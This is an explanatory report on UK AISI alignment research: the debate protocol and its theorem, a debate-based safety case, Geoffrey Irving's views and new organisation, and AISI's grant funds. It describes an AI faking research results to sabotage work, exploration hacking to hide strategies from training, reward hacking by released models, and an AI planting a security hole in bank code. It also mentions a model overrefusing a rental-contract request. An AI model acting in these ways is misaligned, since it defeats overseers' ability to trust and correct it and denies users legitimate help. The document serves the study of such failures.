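The main theorem compares what honest and dishonest provers can earn. If an argument has d levels of subclaims, an honest prover with a stable argument can expect at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on nearly every question. Against a good enough estimator, a prover that is right a fraction p of the time can expect at most p/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error term. A prover that wants the full reward therefore has to be right nearly always. The limit on the estimator's computation depends heavily on stability. With two levels, the honest reward is 1/64 when ρ is 4 but 1/1,728 when ρ is 12. The error term has to shrink with the reward, which raises the limit by a factor of about 730.

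If the prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim even if it is true. This makes the system less useful but does not reward lying. No one knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, had an error in the main theorem's definition of stability. Three co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed it, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. For about a year, the published proof behind AISI's main answer to obfuscated arguments did not work. In June 2026, Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with a podcast, that "we don't have a good solution to this problem".

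A month before the debate paper, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, showed how such a protocol might fit into a safety case. Irving was a co-author of this one too. They imagined an AI system doing research inside an AI company, where it might sabotage the work by faking results. The system works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. The company would have to defend four claims:

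1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays the game well gives correct answers most of the time.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate from rising.
4. The few remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster.

The fourth claim is partly arithmetic. A system that takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1% should make about ten errors, which is too few if sabotage needs 50 bad actions. Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if a hostile system had chosen it. The calculation only works where a single mistake does little damage, so it would not cover a system that could cause a catastrophe with one action.

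The first claim has the largest gap. A model might avoid trying certain strategies in training so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. Buhl and colleagues had several ideas for detecting this but no reliable method. Their argument also requires human judges without serious systematic biases, which they expected to be one of the hardest parts. They called the overall argument "not strong with current techniques".

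Their kind of argument is an *asymptotic guarantee*. Resolution, the organisation Irving founded in 2026, defines this as an assurance that a training method will make unsafe behaviour tolerably rare if quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Researchers have such guarantees for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, the technology behind all frontier models. The debate theorem describes the best strategies but does not show that training a neural network will find them. Training could settle on a worse strategy, or "large enough" could mean more computing than anyone can afford. The best evidence Buhl and colleagues could offer was that computers can efficiently solve games of this type when a table can list every option, which they noted is not true of their game.

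### From "not fast enough" to "now"

Irving was fairly hopeful in his 2024 post, writing that races between companies can make the risks worse "but are not inevitable". On 30 July 2025, in the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, he called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". He said progress was "not happening fast enough" and that highly capable misaligned systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control". He had the same worry about pace in 2024, but now he had money to offer researchers who could help.

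When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because most of the research he cared about seemed to need a company's models and computing power. "This was a bad take!" he wrote in his farewell post of May 2026. He now believed that company safety teams worked within a narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that independent researchers might find the strategies that work.

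Irving went further in an 80,000 Hours interview on 29 June. Tom Reed, a former AISI colleague, asked him when would be the right time to slow AI development down. Irving said "Now" and added that a careful analysis would probably put the right time in the past. He thought superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would most likely arrive within two to three years. A slowdown would give developers time to use safer training methods, even if those methods were two to ten times slower. He thought one company would find it hard to slow down alone, but that agreement among fewer than ten people, mainly company chiefs and national leaders, could be enough. He accepted that the world would lose some of the benefits of stronger models.

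This is a much stronger position than the one he took publicly as an official, though it follows from what he wrote in 2024. If safety methods will work given enough time, and AI is advancing too quickly to allow that time, slowing down is an obvious remedy. An official could not easily have called for a slowdown while ministers were promoting AI as a source of growth, so his views may have changed less than his public statements did.

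### Will good behaviour carry over?

Much of Irving's pessimism comes from a disagreement about generalisation, meaning how a model behaves in situations unlike its training. He told 80,000 Hours that the disagreement began in conversations at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019 with Amodei, his co-author on debate and now Anthropic's chief executive. As Irving remembers it, Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers made it larger. Irving expects a "phase shift" at some point beyond human ability. All the evidence of good behaviour so far comes from models that people can still supervise, and he sees no strong reason to think the behaviour will continue once they can't.

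As an example, Irving said that around 2022 his team at DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things, and it did this fairly well. When they then taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. He also said that a Go program trained against one weak opponent learns bad habits that happen to beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. Human judges could become the weak opponent if a model learns to get past them instead of learning to behave well.

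Reed gave him the best reply, that generalisation improves with ability. Sparrow was a weak model by today's standards, and a much more capable one would surely understand that a rule against racism covers poems. On this view, the systems Irving fears most are the least likely to repeat Sparrow's mistake. Irving himself mentioned an OpenAI paper in which training on some kinds of good behaviour led to other kinds.

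Irving agreed that better models probably generalise better, but said that developers were relying on this too heavily. His first example, that Anthropic's Claude Fable had refused to help with his rental contract because it suspected a cyber-attack, was weak. Such a refusal is annoying but hardly a sign of dangerous aims. His point about reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, is more convincing. Companies have tried hard to eliminate it, but their released models still do it. Those models are capable enough to understand what people want, so understanding a rule does not ensure that a model follows it.

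Irving's best argument is that some training failures may be impossible to correct. A company whose training methods fail to make a model more capable ends up with a weak model, notices and tries again, but it may not get a second attempt if those methods fail to make a superintelligent model safe. That difference would matter even if both kinds of failure were equally likely, say 20% each time. This is a good reason not to rely heavily on Amodei's view being right, though it does not show that a phase shift will happen. Irving supports that claim with analogies rather than direct evidence, and nobody can test either view on a superintelligent model yet.

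Irving is less pessimistic than some people in the field. In August 2026 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said that current human institutions could not align superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

### Resolution

Irving announced in May 2026 that he was leaving AISI for family reasons and moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area. In June he and several colleagues launched a non-profit there called Sequent. Its founders included Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI's alignment team, and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who had given up a tenured post to work on alignment at the research group Timaeus. Other members of the AISI team joined them. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported the launch under the founders' slogan, "alignment is not on track". Clark is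 a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies whose approach the founders criticised.

Two weeks later they changed the name to Resolution. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a friend of his had recently started a company also called Sequent.

The founders did not think any single line of research was likely to succeed, so they planned to pursue several at once, including debate, theories of how neural networks learn, and the study of models' personalities. They still wanted asymptotic guarantees, but aimed to prove them only under simplifying assumptions about training, not for real neural networks. They hoped AI systems would do much of the work, because a computer can check a mathematical proof more easily than most other kinds of research. They also wanted to be free to publicise bad news. Resolution wrote that if they found only obstacles to alignment, it would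 be "easier to be loud from the outside" than from within an AI company.

Resolution's founders said in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that the philanthropic funder confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. Of the total, $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that within a couple of months Resolution had merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff.

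The plan to automate research revived a worry Irving had at DeepMind, that safety work can also speed up AI. When a group of theorists joined, they wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that joining did not mean they endorsed all of its other work. They expected the organisation to avoid automation research that might make AI more capable in general.

Irving remained an adviser to AISI. In his farewell post he invited experienced researchers to "come and do my job".

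## Which outside research did the institute fund?

After the 2024 election, AISI paid outside researchers through three grant programmes. The first two offered up to £200,000 for work on a wide range of risks. The third, the Alignment Project, offered up to £1 million and dealt only with AI systems that might act against people's intentions.

| Programme | Opened | Purpose | Total | Largest grant | Awards |
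|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | October 2024 | Protecting society as AI spreads through it | £8.5m planned, £4m of it in a first phase | £200,000 | 20 |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | Open problems in AI security and safety | £5m | £200,000 | AISI's grants page gives no figure |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | Alignment and control of advanced AI | £15m at launch, £27m by February 2026 | £1m, with exceptions possible | 60 |

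### The two smaller programmes

The Systemic AI Safety Grants began as a Conservative plan. Sunak's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced them at a summit in Seoul on 22 May 2024, according to Carter's *UK putting £8.5m into research that helps protect society from AI risks*. Sunak called the general election the same day. Before the grants, AISI had mostly studied the models themselves. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* argues that risk also depends on the systems and infrastructure around a model. For example, a model that makes occasional mistakes does little damage in one office but could do a great deal if every hospital used it to set drug doses.

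Labour kept the scheme and opened it on 15 October 2024. Ministers asked for research on deepfakes, misinformation, cyber-attacks and unexpected AI failures in areas such as finance, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. They planned to award about 20 grants in the £4 million first phase and promised the rest of the money "in due course". Applicants had to be based in the UK but could have foreign partners.

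AISI selected 20 projects, as planned. Its grants page mentions no second phase, so the other £4.5 million may never have reached researchers under that name.

The Challenge Fund opened to applications from universities and non-profits worldwide on 5 March 2025, three weeks after AISI changed its name. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* linked the fund to the institute's "renewed security focus". But the fund also covered human oversight of systems that act on their own, and Hogarth described alignment and oversight as two of the main open questions in "technical AI safety".

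The AI Security Institute (AISI) normally paid its grants only at the end of a project, once it had approved a final report. This was hard on small organisations, because a small charity may not be able to cover a researcher's salary while it waits, as a university can. The government said it would announce successful projects within 12 weeks, but AISI's timetable allowed up to 30, with 12 for the shortlist, up to six for full applications and 12 for a decision. The £5 million budget was enough for between 25 grants at the £200,000 maximum and 100 at the £50,000 minimum.

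### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. The UK government named three public bodies among the backers: Canada's AI Safety Institute and two British funding agencies, UK Research and Innovation and ARIA. The industry backers were Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The other backers were the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund.

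These backers allowed AISI to offer cloud computing and access to investors as well as grants. Universities and non-profits could get grants, typically between £50,000 and £1 million. AWS promised up to £5 million in cloud computing credits so that academics could run experiments their universities could not normally afford. Companies could seek venture capital in exchange for a share of the business.

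A board of seven advisers was to guide the fund's research focus. Two, Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The others were Zico Kolter, Andrea Lincoln, Buck Shlegeris, Sydney Levine and Marcelo Mattar, whose fields range from computer science to psychology. Goldwasser and Lincoln praised the search for provable guarantees, the kind Irving hoped to get from debate.

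The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists two questions that the fund set researchers. The first was how to prevent AI systems from endangering collective security even when they may try to. The second was how to design systems that do not try. For example, an AI that writes software for a bank might hide a security hole in it. Research on the first question would look for ways to catch the hole before anyone installs the software, and research on the second would look for ways to train an AI that never plants one. A good answer to the first question would provide some protection if work on the second failed.

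AISI grouped these questions by academic discipline so that an economist or a cryptographer could find problems in their own field without first learning the rest of alignment research. It accepted theory and experiments, and welcomed policy work if it served the fund's priorities.

### From application to award

University teams seeking a grant had six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to submit an expression of interest. The form in the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words for the problem and how to solve it, 500 for the planned results and timetable, and 200 for the budget. The team's leader needed an employment contract with the university, so most PhD students could join a team but not lead one.

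AISI judged each proposal on its relevance, feasibility and originality, on whether anyone could act on the results, and on the team's ability to deliver. A proposal had to pass on all five, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The timetable gave AISI one week for this, and there were more than 800 proposals.

A shortlisted team then had about four weeks to write a full application with the help of a research sponsor, an expert AISI assigned to improve the plan and the budget. The sponsor did not sit on the assessment panel, because AISI wanted to avoid "advocacy bias". The panel made recommendations to a selection board, which made the decisions. The fund's backers could also score applications by their own criteria.

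AISI planned to give applicants its decision in November. Successful teams would have two weeks to sign an agreement and would ideally start work within another two. AISI would pay them monthly in arrears if they reported progress, which was easier to manage than the Challenge Fund's single payment. Researchers would own any intellectual property they developed but had to give the fund a free licence to use it. Their freedom to publish depended on the funder, and AISI warned that projects with venture capital might involve commercial information that needed protection.

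The government announced the first awards on 20 February 2026. AISI had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Slightly under 7.5% of applications succeeded. About one in eight made the shortlist, and nearly 60% of those won funding. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported that the 60 projects were in eight countries.

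### What the researchers are studying

One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, for a system it calls Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, though this only helps if the words reflect how the components reach their answers. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive people or pursue a hidden aim. The system also tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it, so it could learn that many people hold an opinion without treating the opinion as a fact.

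Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University are studying how to make the results of training more predictable. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until it makes few errors. Many different sets of numbers can achieve this, and developers can't easily predict which one their usual methods will reach. Two models with equally good scores might behave differently in a new situation, which was Irving's main worry about generalisation. Silverstein and Ganguli are testing a method called Energy Conserving Descent, whose results should follow a known probability distribution. A developer would then know the odds of each result, though not which one training would produce.

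They also want to find out whether developers could shift those odds from simple, misaligned solutions towards more complex, aligned ones. That would help only if aligned solutions tend to be more complex, which is an open question.

A third project applies economics. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues study how rules and information affect what people do, such as how an auction's rules affect bids. They plan to model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time and the resulting trade-offs. They are also looking at memory. A developer can build an AI system that forgets a conversation, which an employer can't make an employee do, and this may offer ways of influencing the system's behaviour that don't work on people.

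Researchers from Stanford's department of management science and engineering (MS&E) are working on two more projects, according to the department's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. In one, Benjamin Van Roy is developing a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system. In the other, John Duchi, Van Roy and Ramesh Johari are asking what data an AI system would need to reflect people's honest preferences. Companies already train models on people's ratings, so a method for distinguishing honest preferences from misleading ones could be useful fairly soon.

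### How much money, and what happened to the second round

It is not clear how much of the fund's money went to these 60 projects. In February 2026 the government said that new contributions had brought the total "now available" to more than £27 million and that a second round would open in the summer, which suggests some of the money was for later grants. But by August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed £27 million as the amount already awarded, to "over 60 projects", in the first round alone. Resolution's founders, some of whom had worked on the AISI team that ran the fund, call it "the £30m Alignment Project".

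OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* offers some support for AISI's later account. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, about £5.6 million, and said its money would pay for more projects in the current round, so a large part of the £27 million probably went to the first 60 projects. But some of it may not have, and the total may include AWS's computing credits, so any figure for the average grant would be a guess.

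The second round did not open that summer. By August AISI said on its site that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. In 2025 it had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for future rounds.

### AISI's own budget

AISI had a budget of £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year. DSIT (2025) planned to give it £60 million in each of the next four years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported figures in June 2025 that match the four-year total of £240 million: the government set aside £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan and gave AISI 12% of it.

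DSIT said the money was "to maintain current operations". The allocation is a 9% cut in cash terms, followed by three years without an increase for inflation. DSIT's total research budget was due to grow faster than inflation, and ARIA's was due to rise from £184 million to £400 million a year by 2029/30. DSIT described all these figures as a guide, so AISI could still receive more or less.

The two smaller programmes, the first phase of the systemic grants and the whole Challenge Fund, together came to £9 million, about a seventh of AISI's budget for 2025/26. The Alignment Project's £27 million was nearly half of a £60 million annual budget. The official announcements do not specify AISI's share, but a fund of that size would be difficult to run without partners.

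### Is the fund too small?

When the fund launched, *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a post on an effective altruism forum, said that £15 million "doesn't seem huge" and guessed that it was less than Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, spent on AI safety each year.

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* made a narrower comparison, counting only technical work on alignment and oversight. It found that Open Philanthropy, Transformer's main funder, had spent about $12 million on such work the year before, while the new fund was worth about $20 million. This is a strong reply to the objection, but it slightly flatters AISI because the $20 million would support projects lasting up to two years. Transformer also noted that the fund was much smaller than ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme.

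The comparison looked much worse for AISI by mid-2026, when Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had awarded $160 million to Resolution. The unconditional part alone, $108 million, was about three times the Alignment Project's £27 million.

Resolution's founders said a lack of experienced researchers to start new organisations was one of the obstacles to spending the money available. A fund that brings economists and physicists into the field may help with this in a way that a grant to one large organisation does not. But OpenAI said its money would go to proposals that experts had already reviewed, which suggests that AISI had more good proposals than it could pay for, at least before OpenAI joined. The fund was large for its field in 2025 but not a year later, and it had no second round.

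### Should AI companies pay for it?

Anthropic backed the fund from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the £27 million. AISI tests models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It already relied on companies' goodwill for access to the models, and now it also relied on some of those companies for grant money. A government body in that position might hesitate to publish a damaging test result, even if nobody asked it to hold back.

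Announcing its grant, OpenAI addressed part of this concern. It said the money did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one, and that Renaissance Philanthropy, another of the fund's backers, was helping to administer it. This is believable for the first round, because OpenAI joined months after the deadline for full applications. It is less reassuring in general, because AISI's guidance lets backers score proposals by their own criteria. Anthropic was a backer throughout the selection.

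Members of the advisory board have similar links. Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, and Bengio advises a fund that gave money to the non-profit he founded. AISI said it would take conflicts of interest into account. Under its published procedure, a selection board makes the funding decisions, not the advisers.

In Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, criticised the new backers, warning against depending on foreign technology giants that could influence how Britain governs its data. Boost had a commercial reason to say this because Civo competes with Amazon and Microsoft. Alignment grants do not give either company control of British data.

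There is a fairly good case for taking the companies' money. It goes to outside researchers, while the government pays for AISI's testing, and OpenAI's contribution was less than a tenth of AISI's budget for the year. Companies that profit from AI arguably ought to help pay for research into its dangers. There is no public evidence that the grants have affected a test. The rule that lets the companies score proposals is harder to defend, because a company could favour research that suits its own approach. AISI could end that right and still keep the money.
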